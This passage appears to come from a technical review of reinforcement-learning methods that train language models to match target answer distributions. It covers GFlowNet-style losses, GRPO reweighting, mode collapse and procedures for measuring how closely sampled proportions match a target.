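where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated them. If the policy matched the target, every term would equal $\log Z$. Before then, the average is too low: by the earlier rearrangement of the KL-penalized objective, its expected value is $\log Z - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p)$. (Averaging the ratios $R/\pi$ themselves, as DPG does, would estimate $Z$ without this bias.) At the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are the same, the estimate is just $b$ times the average reward. The gap for each response is then $b$ times the difference between the average reward and its own, which is the signal that GRPO uses before rescaling.

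| Method | Mathematics, 7B (%) | Mathematics, 32B (%) | LiveCodeBench, 7B (%) | Codeforces rating, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.5 | 38.3 | 32.8 | 1,314 |
| FlowRL | 35.6 | 48.4 | 37.4 | 1,549 |
| FlowRL with random $Z$ | 36.2 | 44.7 | not tested | not tested |
| GFlowRL | 40.9 | 50.4 | 38.6 | 1,646 |

GFlowRL did best in every column. A 14-billion-parameter version reached a rating of 2,048 on Codeforces, a programming contest site that rates competitors as chess federations do. The method also trained stably on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. At 235 billion parameters, it averaged 83.4% on mathematics, compared with 82.4% for GRPO, while FlowRL failed to converge. On the diversity scale from 1 to 5, Liu and colleagues scored GRPO at 1.21, FlowRL at 2.64 and GFlowRL at 3.93.

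The in-batch estimate doesn't explain all of GFlowRL's lead over FlowRL. GFlowRL also clips unusually large gaps, and without clipping its 7B average was 37.0%, so clipping accounts for most of the lead. The 7B figures for GRPO and FlowRL are identical to those published with FlowRL, which suggests that Liu and colleagues reused them. If so, GFlowRL had 16 responses per prompt while GRPO and FlowRL had 8, and they were tested at different sampling temperatures.

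The random-number experiment is weaker evidence than it looks that the value of $\log Z$ doesn't matter. On the policy's own samples, $\log Z$ has no effect on the average update when responses are equally long, so random values can only add noise. They added little here because they mostly fell between $-1.5$ and $2.5$, while $b\,\hat{r}$ is $+15$ or $-15$ when half the responses to a prompt are correct. At 32 billion parameters, the learned network beat random numbers by 3.7 points. In another comparison, replacing $\log Z$ with a constant gave only 25.3% at 7 billion parameters, barely above the untrained model's 23.0%. It is hard to see why a constant would do so much worse than random numbers if the value doesn't matter.

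Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, found a use for the learned network. Their method, PACED-RL, changes the target by putting the policy from the previous step in place of the reference model. For a given policy, the value of $\log Z$ that minimizes the average loss then satisfies

$$\log Z = b \cdot (\text{accuracy}) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi),$$

where accuracy is the share of the old policy's responses that are correct. Successive policies are so similar that omitting the KL term changed the estimated accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points. The network can therefore predict how hard every problem in the dataset is for the current policy, which took a tenth of a second in a training step of six minutes. PACED-RL trains on the problems with a predicted accuracy closest to 50%, where the model has the most to learn. It also stores correct solutions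 to problems whose difficulty it misjudged, and trains on them again.

The predictions were useful but rough. After about 20 steps, their correlation with measured accuracy stayed above 0.5. Given pairs of problems that differed by a small edit, the network identified the harder one 65% to 70% of the time.

| Method | Average, 1.5B model (%) | Average, 7B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FlowRL | 27.1 | 36.5 |
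| GRPO | 29.1 | 37.2 |
| Difficulty estimated from past results | 30.4 | 38.6 |
| PACED-RL without stored solutions | 30.2 | not tested |
| PACED-RL | 32.1 | 40.1 |

Choosing problems with the partition function thus worked about as well as keeping a record of past results, and the rest of the gain came from the stored solutions. FlowRL did worse than GRPO in these runs, which used different starting models and a response limit of 3,072 tokens instead of 8,192. Kim and colleagues also found that FlowRL improved when they replaced its network with an average over the batch, which supports Liu and colleagues.

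PACED-RL and FlowRL are more consistent than they seem. In both, the network can learn only a value close to the average reward for a prompt, which is far from the true $\log Z$ until the policy matches the target. PACED-RL uses $b = 20$ and rewards of 0 and 1. For a problem with 50% accuracy, the network's best value is 10, while the true $\log Z$ is $\ln(0.5 + 0.5e^{20})$, or 19.3. FlowRL standardizes its rewards to average zero on every prompt, so its network has almost nothing to learn. Random numbers near zero would therefore be expected to do as well, as they did at 7 billion parameters.

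PACED-RL also doesn't use a fixed target. If each step reached its own target, the odds of a correct response would rise by a factor of $e^{20}$ per step, and accuracy would approach 100%, with no limit set by the reference model.

### Dividing by length changes the target

Both FlowRL and GFlowRL claim to sample in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(b\,r(y))$. The losses they use have a different optimum, because they divide the log probabilities by the length of the response but leave the reward as it is. Setting the gap to zero gives

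$$\frac{1}{|y|} \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = b\,r(y) - \log Z, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp\left(|y|\left(b\,r(y) - \log Z\right)\right).$$

If all responses have the same length $L$, the factor $\exp(-L \log Z)$ is a constant and

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp\left(L\,b\,r(y)\right).$$

The reward in the exponent is $L$ times larger than in the stated target. Suppose people prefer coffee 51% to 49%, the reference model gives both answers equal probability, and $b = 1$. The stated target is 51/49, but the implied target is 98/2 for 100-token responses and 99.995/0.005 for 250-token responses, which is the collapse that distribution matching is supposed to prevent.

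Liu and colleagues derive the same formula in an appendix, but describe the effect as a mild bias, arguing that responses to a given reasoning problem vary only modestly in length and that the bias vanishes when lengths are about equal. The distortion between long and short responses does vanish in that case, but the factor of $L$ remains even when all lengths are identical.

The factor of $L$ does little harm in the tasks studied. When every correct response has the same reward, a multiplier cannot change the proportions among correct responses of equal length. The stated target already excludes nearly all incorrect responses if $b$ is 8 or 15. The accuracy results therefore remain valid, but they would not carry over to a reward model whose scores differ slightly between good answers.

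GFlowRL's test of $b$ fits the sharper, implied target better than the stated one. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time, and rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Under the stated target, accuracy should be 23% at $b = 1$ and 99.96% at $b = 10$. Under the implied target, it should be close to 100% at both. After 100 training steps, GFlowRL averaged 37.9% on the benchmarks at $b = 1$ and 37.7% at $b = 10$. This isn't proof, because clipping the gaps would also make $b$ matter less.

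Unequal lengths add a second distortion. On the same problem, suppose half of the reference model's correct solutions have 500 tokens and half have 1,500. At zero loss, incorrect solutions have almost no probability, and the probability of each correct solution rises by a factor that compounds with every token. The long solutions therefore get 87% of the probability and the short ones 13%. With lengths of 900 and 1,100 tokens, the split is 61/39. The distortion is larger on harder problems, because correct solutions start with less probability and must increase by more. Whether it is mild depends on how much lengths vary, and the remark in the appendix includes no measurements.

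FlowRL's standardized rewards also remove the size of a preference before the loss is computed. If half the responses in a group suggest coffee and half suggest tea, standardizing turns their rewards into $+1$ and $-1$ whether people prefer coffee 51/49 or 99/1.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PowerFlow*, avoid the factor of $L$ by dividing the log of the target score by length as well:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\log Z'(x) + \frac{1}{|y|} \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{P(y|x)}\right)^2, \qquad \pi(y|x) = \frac{P(y|x)}{Z'(x)^{|y|}} \text{ at zero loss}.$$

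Responses of equal length now keep exactly the proportions of the target score $P$. The proportions between responses of different lengths are still distorted, but Chen and colleagues prove that this distortion is the smallest change to the target, measured by reverse KL, that gives the same average length. A developer could use this loss to match preferences by setting $P = \pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$.

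Their own target needs no external rewards. It is the original model's probability raised to a power, which they set to 4 to concentrate a model on its most likely reasoning and to 0.5 to make its creative writing more varied. With a power above 1, plain trajectory balance made responses collapse to a few tokens. The target itself favors short responses. If every token has a probability of 50%, a 10-token response is about a thousand times as likely as a 20-token one, and raising the probabilities to the fourth power makes it about a trillion times as likely. Correcting for length therefore replaces the target with a more useful one.

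PowerFlow raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six reasoning benchmarks from 25.0% to 42.2%, about the same as GRPO trained with correct answers (42.4%). Lowering the sampling temperature alone gave 35.9%. In creative writing, the flattened models produced more varied responses than the original models, and another language model rated those responses higher for quality.

### Which studies tested the match

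| Study | Stated target | Test of the match | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* | Uniform random numbers | KL divergence of 0.0000975 | None |
| The same, other tasks | Posteriors over text | None | Accuracy, similarity, variety |
| Kwon and colleagues | Reward from wins and losses | None | Win rate, variety |
| *FlowRL* | Reference model times exponentiated reward | None on text | Accuracy, judged variety |
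| Liu and colleagues | As for FlowRL | Plots of an artificial target with three peaks | Accuracy, judged variety |
| Kim and colleagues | Previous policy times exponentiated reward | None | Accuracy, pass@k |
| Chen and colleagues | Power of the original model's probability | Order of pairs of responses | Accuracy, variety, judged quality |

Only the random-number experiment measured how closely a language model's proportions matched its target. Chen and colleagues found that about 91% of pairs of responses were in the same order as under their ideal target, but a policy that turned a 51/49 split into 99/1 would also preserve the order. In the test by Liu and colleagues, GFlowRL spread its samples over more than one of the three peaks after 500 steps, while GRPO concentrated on one and FlowRL's samples were nearly uniform. The test used points in a 100-dimensional space instead of text, so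 it can't show the effect of dividing by text length.

A small extension of the random-number task could test how these losses differ. A developer would start from a model that, when asked for one of two fixed 100-token answers, gives each half the time. They would then train it with rewards set for a 51/49 split and count how often it gives each answer. Plain trajectory balance and PowerFlow's version should produce the first answer 51% of the time. A loss that divides only the log probabilities by length should produce it 98% of the time.

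## Reweighting outcomes within group-based reinforcement learning

GFlowNet losses replace the usual reinforcement learning update. A smaller change is to keep that update and alter its rewards. Most work of this kind starts from GRPO, because the group of responses it samples for each prompt can also be used to estimate roughly how often the policy produces each answer.

### How frequency multiplies an update

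GRPO draws $G$ responses to a prompt and converts each reward $R_i$ into an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes each response more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. If every response has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group has no effect.

Suppose coffee and tea both earn a reward of 1 and an unreadable answer earns 0. A group of eight contains four coffee responses, two tea responses and two unreadable ones. The average reward is 0.75, and each readable response has an advantage of 0.58. The total advantage is 2.3 for the coffee responses and 1.2 for the tea responses. Coffee is reinforced twice as much only because it appeared twice as often, and the next group will probably contain more of it.

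*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* adds that an answer with a probability well below $1/G$ usually doesn't appear in the group, so training doesn't reinforce it and it loses probability to the answers that do appear. In a small simulation in the same paper, three correct outputs began with equal probability, but GRPO ended up producing just one of them, and which one depended on chance.

### Inverse probability scaling

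Sinha and colleagues cancel this effect by dividing each reward by the frequency of its outcome in the group:

$$\tilde{r}(o) = \frac{r(o)}{\max(\hat{p}(o),\, \epsilon)}.$$

Here $\hat{p}(o)$ is the share of the group's responses with outcome $o$, and $\epsilon$ is a small floor that prevents extreme values. The rest of GRPO stays the same.

Suppose six responses in a group of eight suggest coffee and two suggest tea, all with a reward of 1. Plain GRPO makes no update. With inverse scaling, each coffee response scores $1/0.75 = 1.33$ and each tea response scores $1/0.25 = 4$. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.15, so the advantages are −0.58 for each coffee response and +1.73 for each tea response. These sum to −3.5 for coffee and +3.5 for tea, and the update moves the policy toward an even split.

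To find where this process stops, Sinha and colleagues use a simplified policy with one adjustable number, $z_i$, for each outcome, and probabilities $p_i$ equal to the softmax of these numbers. Under ordinary reward maximization, each number changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\left(r_i - \sum_k p_k r_k\right).$$

The $p_i$ in front is the frequency effect. Replacing every $r_i$ with $r_i/p_i$ turns the average reward into the plain sum of the rewards, $S = \sum_k r_k$, and gives

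$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\left(\frac{r_i}{p_i} - S\right) = r_i - p_i S.$$

This is zero when $p_i = r_i/S$, so each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. An outcome's probability falls if it is above this value and rises if it is below. Sinha and colleagues prove that the simplified policy reaches this point from any start if no reward is negative and at least one is positive. As with other raw-reward targets, a 51/49 split requires exponentiated Bradley–Terry rewards.

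### Whether collapse is inevitable

The paper also makes a stronger claim, that maximizing expected reward leads inevitably to collapse, whatever the exploration strategy or regularization. The argument rests on the ratio between two outcomes, which changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the outcome's reward minus the average reward. Sinha and colleagues say the more common outcome gains even when all rewards are equal. But in that case every $a_i$ is zero, and the formula gives no drift at all.

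A policy drifts toward one of two equally good answers only if it also gives some worse answers, because these make the advantage of the good ones positive. Suppose the policy suggests coffee 30% of the time and tea 20%, and the other half of its responses are worthless. Coffee starts with 60% of the good responses. If training follows the equations exactly, coffee's share rises to 73% when 95% of all responses are good, 83% when 99% are, and 93% when 99.9% are. The drift slows as the worthless responses disappear, so how far the policy collapses onto coffee depends on when training stops.

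With unequal rewards, an early lead can also reverse. Suppose three answers have rewards of 0.9, 1 and 0 and probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, respectively. At first, the 0.9 answer's lead over the better answer grows. Once the answer with reward 0 has become rare enough, the average reward exceeds 0.9, so the 0.9 answer's advantage becomes negative. With exact updates, the best answer eventually dominates, although a real training run might stop sampling it before then.

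A KL penalty or an entropy bonus changes the objective and therefore the optimum. With an entropy bonus of weight $\tau$ and a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones, the optimum divides probability evenly among the correct responses and gives each incorrect one $e^{-1/\tau}$ times as much. Training may not reach this optimum. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, an entropy bonus raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average pass@64 only from 74.8% to 75.0%, and a measure of how much the equations in correct solutions differed fell from 0.182 to 0.154.

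The frequency effect also depends on how the update works. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) considers an ideal update that directly picks the best new distribution, subject to a penalty for moving away from the current one. This update multiplies the probabilities of all responses with the same reward by the same factor, so a 60/40 split between two correct answers stays 60/40. Changing a language model's parameters affects many responses at once, so real updates match neither idealization.

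Collapse is still common in practice. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter model on five kinds of problem with several correct solutions, before and after training with three reinforcement learning objectives. Correct solutions became less varied in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On Python problems, the model solved 73 of 128 test prompts in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 after. They prove that rewards of 0 and 1 don't themselves favor concentration, and attribute the collapse to the training dynamics.

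### Results on grids, hypotheses and molecules

Sinha and colleagues first tested inverse scaling on two- and four-dimensional grids with a known target distribution, which gives each cell a probability proportional to its reward. The policy starts in one corner, moves one step at a time along an axis, and collects a reward where it stops. The reward has four equally high peaks on the two-dimensional grid and sixteen on the four-dimensional one.

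They then trained Gemma-3 4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on puzzles with a complete list of valid answers. The model had to propose causal graphs that fit a set of observations, block structures that match a view from above, or logical expressions that fit a partial table of inputs and outputs. Each valid answer earned a reward of 1. The percentages are the share of valid answers that the trained model found.

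| Test | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to target, two-dimensional grid | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.003 |
| Distance to target, four-dimensional grid | 0.00052 | 0.00052 | 0.00037 |
| Causal graphs found | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| Block structures found | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions found | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

The two-dimensional result is strong evidence that the correction works when outcomes are few and easy to identify. The distances are probably averages per cell, since a policy with most of its probability on one of four equal peaks would have a total distance of at least 0.5. They are therefore useful for comparing methods on the same grid, but not for judging how closely a policy matches the target. In four dimensions, inverse scaling reduced the distance by only 29%.

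GRPO's failure on the grid may come partly from the number of paths to each peak. In a separate test, two outcomes had equal rewards, but 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. After training, GRPO with an entropy bonus chose the first almost every time, while inverse scaling kept the two about equally common. An entropy bonus over whole paths gives more probability to outcomes with more paths, just as a softmax over strings gives more to answers with more wordings. The optimum under that bonus would be an 83/17 split here, so training made the imbalance worse than the objective required. A standard GFlowNet corrects for multiple paths with its backward policy, but Sinha and colleagues compared their method only with GRPO and FlowRL.

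The language-model results show a large gain in coverage, but they don't establish that the valid answers appeared equally often, which is the target when all rewards are 1. The paper also gives no figures for the model before training, so inverse scaling might have preserved variety that GRPO destroyed, or it might have added variety the original model lacked.

In drug design, the method replaced the learning algorithm in REINVENT, a widely used system for generating molecules. Within a budget of 10,000 evaluations, it found 7,371 different molecules with rewards above 0.80, while REINVENT found 5,695. Above 0.85, it found 1,580 and REINVENT found 418. On a task with stricter rules for synthesis and half the budget, it found 1,478 molecules above 0.80 and REINVENT found one. The comparison did not include a plain GRPO run, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from inverse scaling.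 The scaling has no effect when all the molecules in a group are different, because they then have the same frequency.

### The limits of small groups

The theory uses exact probabilities, but the algorithm estimates them from a small group of responses. Suppose the target is 90% coffee and 10% tea, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.1. In a group of eight with one tea response, tea's share is 12.5%, above its target. Its scaled reward is $0.1/0.125 = 0.8$, while each coffee response scores $0.9/0.875 = 1.03$, so the update makes tea less likely. The effect is stronger with more tea responses. If a group contains no tea, all scores are equal and the model isn't updated. No group of eight can therefore raise the probability of tea, and tea will eventually disappear.

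With two outcomes, the method can preserve only those whose target share is above $1/G$, where $G$ is the number of responses sampled per prompt. A group of eight is enough for a 51/49 split, but preserving an outcome with a 2% target share would take more than 50 responses per prompt. The method also doesn't help an outcome that is already too rare to be sampled, even if its target share is above the threshold.

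Sinha and colleagues varied the group size and the floor $\epsilon$ on the causal-graph task. With groups of four, the model found 17.6% of the valid graphs, barely more than with GRPO. With groups of eight, it found 27.5% with a low floor and 42.0% with $\epsilon = 0.2$, which limits the multiplier for a single response to 5 instead of 8. The researchers describe a tradeoff between accurate estimates and stable updates, but the pattern is irregular. Raising the floor from 0.01 to 0.2 lowered the result from 32.1% to 25.6% at a group size of 32, but the same change increased it from 36.5% to 42.2% at a group size of 64. The 43.9% in the main comparison is the best result from the 15 settings.

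d'Aliberti and colleagues save the first correct example of each distinct solution and regularly train on all the saved examples for a prompt with equal weight, so a solution keeps its influence even if the policy stops producing it. In a model with half a billion parameters, combining this with a reinforcement learning method called MaxRL gave a pass@8 90% higher than a GRPO variant did, and 1.9 times the effective number of distinct solutions. The approach pushes toward equal shares, though a developer could instead weight the saved examples by the desired proportions. It can't help with solutions that the policy has never found.

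### Deciding which responses share an outcome

Inverse scaling needs a rule for deciding when two responses count as the same. On the puzzles, Sinha and colleagues used a program to convert each answer to a standard form, so that logically equivalent expressions such as "x and y" and "y and x" matched. Open-ended text has no such form. If the program compares exact strings, eight recommendations of coffee or tea will probably count as eight different outcomes. Each then has a frequency of 1/8, so every reward is multiplied by eight. GRPO's standardization removes that multiplier, which makes the method equivalent to ordinary GRPO.

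d'Aliberti and colleagues describe the alternatives. Measuring how many words two responses share is cheap, but it can mistake a rewording for a new answer. A second language model can compare meanings, at the cost of an extra model call for each response, and the result depends on that model's judgment. Their own benchmark avoids both by using tasks in which the program that checks an answer also identifies the solution. Even there, the researchers had to decide what counts as different. In graph coloring, two solutions differ if the colorings differ, while in the algebra tasks the same final answer can count twice if the steps were different.

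The choice of grouping changes the target distribution. Suppose espresso, latte and tea all receive a reward of 1. If the developer groups responses by drink type, coffee and tea each get half the probability. If espresso and latte count separately, each of the three drinks gets a third, so coffee's total rises to two-thirds. If the classifier mislabels a strangely worded coffee recommendation as a new drink, that response could also receive up to eight times the normal reward in a group of eight sampled responses, and training would encourage more like it.

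Scaling by outcome doesn't preserve variety within an outcome either. In the two-outcome path test, the policy still settled on a few paths to each destination. If a reward model scores some phrasings higher than others, a policy could recommend coffee and tea in the right proportions but always recommend each in the same words.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (UCPO) avoids grouping by using the policy's own probability for each response instead of a count. Among the $n$ correct responses in a group, response $y_i$ gets the weight

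$$w_i = \frac{1-\tau}{n} + \tau\, \frac{1/\pi(y_i|x)}{\sum_j 1/\pi(y_j|x)},$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction. The total push toward correct responses stays the same, but more of it goes to unlikely ones. Across three models, average pass@64 was 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points higher than with GRPO, while pass@1 ranged from 2.0 points lower to 0.2 points higher.

The formula works on strings, so length is again a problem. A much longer correct response gets nearly all of the correction, even if it makes the same argument as a shorter one. On d'Aliberti and colleagues' five-domain benchmark, storing solutions did better on average than UCPO and several other reweighting methods, some of which had large gains in a single domain.

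### Matching a target inside the group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* keeps GRPO's rewards and adds a second loss. The method, distribution-matching policy optimization (DMPO), gives each response in the group a target share based on its reward and compares this with the policy's share:

$$t_i = \frac{\exp(r_i/\alpha)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/\alpha)}, \qquad q_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(t_i - q_i)^2.$$

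Here $\ell_i$ is the average log probability per token of response $i$, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the target favors high rewards. The complete loss is GRPO's plus $\lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{DM}}$. The paper presents $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DM}}$ as an approximation to forward KL that uses squared error instead to keep the gradient bounded. But the policy generates the group, so the loss can't restore an answer that is missing from the group.

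Averaging over tokens also makes the correction weak for long responses. In the earlier group of six coffee responses and two tea responses, all rewards are equal, so each response has a target share of 12.5%. Suppose each coffee response is three times as likely as each tea response. If the responses are one token long, the policy's shares are 15% for each coffee response and 5% for each tea response, and the loss pushes them together. If they are 100 tokens long, the shares are 12.53% and 12.40%, which leaves almost nothing to correct. When rewards differ, reaching zero loss multiplies the reward difference by the number of tokens, as FlowRL's division by length does. The paper's claim that the policy would sample in proportion to $\exp(r/\alpha)$ at zero loss therefore holds only for one-token responses.

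The experiments used hard optimization problems, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. The main measure, the quality ratio, compares a valid solution with one from a conventional algorithm and counts invalid solutions as zero.

| Method | Quality ratio, text (%) | Quality ratio, images (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.1 | 38.4 | 42.5 |
| FlowRL | not reported | 38.9 | 40.2 |
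| DMPO | 43.9 | 43.1 | 44.5 |

DMPO did better than GRPO on every measure of quality, but none of these measures counts distinct solutions. DMPO's policy also had lower entropy than GRPO's, which the researchers interpret as confident reasoning. The results suggest that the extra loss helps a model find better solutions, but they do not show that it spreads probability over them as the target specifies.

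The paper's comparison of versions of the loss is hard to interpret because the table seems to mix the text and image benchmarks. GRPO's figures match its image results, but the 43.9% score for the full method, which combines GRPO with the matching loss, matches its text result. The full method's image result is 43.1%, compared with 38.5% for the matching loss alone, which is about the same as GRPO alone. The researchers note that the method relies on exact automatic rewards and that extending it to subjective tasks is an open problem.

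### Noise alone can reduce variety

Even a method with no bias toward common answers can lose variety through chance. Huang and colleagues study a model that repeatedly trains on its own sampled responses, each given a reward of 1. The average update is zero, but each update depends on which responses the model happens to sample.

Suppose the policy is split 50/50 between coffee and tea, and a random update moves it to 60/40 or 40/60 with equal probability. Coffee's average share is still 50%, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 in both cases. Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls at every such step if entropy, as a function of the model's parameters, is concave (curves downward) along every possible update. Individual updates can still raise entropy.

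This assumption is restrictive. Entropy is always concave in the probabilities, but it need not be concave in the parameters, which are what training changes. In a model whose only parameter is the log odds between two answers, entropy is concave only while the more common answer has less than about 82% of the probability. Above that, the theorem doesn't apply, and small random changes in the log odds slightly raise expected entropy. Nobody knows how often the condition holds in a network with billions of parameters.

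The researchers also ran the process on the language model Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and entropy declined over the long run. In a second experiment, they gave every response a reward of −1, which penalizes common responses most often. Entropy rose on many steps, as one might expect, but occasional sharp drops outweighed the increases. Each run used a single random seed.

GRPO avoids the simplest form of this noise, since subtracting the group average cancels a reward that is the same for every response. Noise remains in groups with both correct and incorrect responses. In reinforcement learning runs, Huang and colleagues found that subtracting a baseline slowed the loss of entropy, which is consistent with their account. This result doesn't separate noise from the frequency effect, though, because larger updates strengthen both.

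### A penalty on the proportions among correct answers

A policy's entropy can fall without any loss of variety among its correct responses. With rewards of 0 and 1, the policy's entropy is the average of the entropies of its correct and incorrect responses, weighted by accuracy, plus at most 0.69 nats. Suppose correct responses have an entropy of 20 and incorrect ones 60. Raising accuracy from 20% to 80% cuts the total from about 52 to 28, even if the distribution among correct responses stays the same. Huang and colleagues found that incorrect responses usually had several times the entropy of correct ones.

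The usual KL penalty restricts both changes in accuracy and changes in the proportions among correct responses. If training raises a model's accuracy from 10% to 90% and preserves those proportions, each correct response becomes nine times as likely, and the penalty increases because the model has moved away from the reference model. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that a KL penalty strong enough to match the variety of their stored-solution method generally reduced accuracy, although it did better on two domains where the original model's responses were already varied.

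Huang and colleagues propose a conditional KL penalty, which compares only the distributions among correct responses. For each correct response in a group, they compute

$$d_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i|x)}$$

and subtract the average of $d_i$ over the correct responses. The result, times a weight $\beta$, is deducted from the reward. Incorrect responses have no penalty. A general rise in accuracy adds the same amount to every $d_i$, so the subtraction removes it.

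Suppose all eight responses in the group with six coffee and two tea responses count as correct. The policy chooses coffee 75% of the time and tea 25%, while the reference model chooses each half the time. Then $d_i$ is 0.41 for coffee and −0.69 for tea, and its average over the eight responses is 0.13. Each coffee response loses $0.27\beta$ and each tea response gains $0.82\beta$, which moves the policy back toward an even split.

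The penalty applies only when a group has at least two correct responses, and on average its strength is proportional to the number of correct responses minus one. With groups of four, the size used in the main experiments, the penalty is about eight times as strong on a problem the model solves 90% of the time as on one it solves 25% of the time, so it protects rare solutions least on hard problems.

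When the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems, a conditional penalty with a weight of 1 preserved the entropy of correct responses about as well as an ordinary KL penalty with a weight of 0.3, and it gave consistently higher accuracy. This advantage lasted for 20 passes through the training data. Models trained with no penalty did best on problems similar to the training set, but their pass@k collapsed on a much harder benchmark. The conditional penalty also beat the ordinary one on that benchmark. These results again come from one seed, and entropy over strings doesn't measure how many distinct solutions remained.

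The penalty preserves the reference model's proportions, however uneven they are. A developer could instead aim for people's preferences by replacing $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i|x)$ with the reward model's score. This substitution is possible because subtracting the average also removes the unknown partition function. The modified penalty would have the usual weaknesses of reverse KL over strings, and Huang and colleagues didn't test it.

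## Measuring whether the proportions were matched

Few of the experiments so far counted how often a trained language model gives each answer and compared the counts with a target. Sinha and colleagues' grid experiments had a known target, but the policy was not a language model.

### A checking procedure

1. Choose prompts for which a survey or a rule supplies the right proportions, and keep some of them out of training.
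2. Sample the model many times on each prompt, in separate conversations, at temperature 1 and without excluding unlikely tokens. The responses then follow the policy's own probabilities.
3. Sort the responses into outcomes, with an extra category for responses that fit none of them.
4. Measure the distance between the outcome shares and the target on each prompt, then average over prompts.

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues followed much of this procedure, sampling 1,000 independent responses to each prompt. They also reworded the prompts in four ways to check that a good match didn't depend on the phrasing used in training.

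Total variation is the easiest distance to interpret. If the target is 60/30/10 and the model produces 75/20/5, the differences are 15, 10 and 5 percentage points, and the total variation is half their sum, or 15 points. Forward KL for the same shares is 0.057, but it becomes infinite if one of the target's answers is missing from the sample, even if the model sometimes gives that answer. Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite in that case. For ordered options, such as "very likely" to "very unlikely", many researchers use Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far along the scale the misplaced probability would have to move.

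The developer has to calculate total variation for each prompt before averaging over prompts, because pooling the responses would make a model that always suggests coffee on one prompt and always suggests tea on another look perfectly balanced. The extra category for unusable responses also matters. If half of a model's responses are unusable and the other half have exactly the right proportions, total variation is 50 points with the extra category and zero without it.

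More samples don't reduce sorting errors. If a classifier mislabels 5% of coffee responses as tea and 5% of tea responses as coffee, a true 90/10 split looks like 86/14. Hand-labeling a few hundred responses gives an estimate of these error rates.

A model's stated percentages can differ from how often it gives each answer, so asking for them can't replace sampling. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes models that correctly report a coin's bias but don't generate heads at that rate. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three models to predict how particular groups would answer World Values Survey questions. On 37% of the questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. The stated percentages were closer than the model's probabilities to the human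 shares, so a developer who relied on them would overestimate how well the model's output matched those shares.

### How many responses to draw

If an outcome's true share is $p$, its share among $N$ independent responses has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

If the true share of an answer is 10%, the standard error of the measured share is 3 percentage points with 100 responses and about 1 point with 1,000. Roughly 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the true share, so 100 responses can't reliably distinguish 10% from 5%. Distinguishing a 51/49 split from an even one takes about 10,000 responses.

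Sampling noise also makes a perfect model look imperfect, because total variation adds the sizes of the errors, so they don't cancel. A model that matched a 60/30/10 target exactly would appear to be about 5 points off with 100 responses and 1.6 points off with 1,000. With ten equally likely answers, these figures rise to 12 and 4 points. The number of responses needed is proportional to the number of outcomes and inversely proportional to the square of the allowed error, a standard result that *Efficient average-case population recovery in the presence of insertions and deletions* (2019) restates. A developer can estimate how far off a perfect model would appear by repeatedly drawing $N$ answers from the target itself and recording the distance each time.

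Surveys also have sampling error. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, estimated its effect by resampling the human respondents and comparing the new answer shares with the original ones. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.031, so a model that scores about 0.03 is as close to the survey as another sample of people would be. An even split over the options had a distance of 0.178.

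If the possible answers are short and the developer has a complete list of them, the developer can compute the model's probability for each one directly instead of sampling. This doesn't work if the model reasons before it answers, because the answer's probability then depends on the reasoning.

### When the samples miss an answer

Suppose the target gives an answer 20% of the time but the policy gives it only 0.1% of the time. The chance that none of 256 sampled responses contains it is $0.999^{256}$, or 77%. If the developer knows the target shares, the absence is obvious, because a matching policy would have given the answer about 51 times. But an energy-based target is only a formula for scoring responses, so the developer may not know that the missing answer exists.

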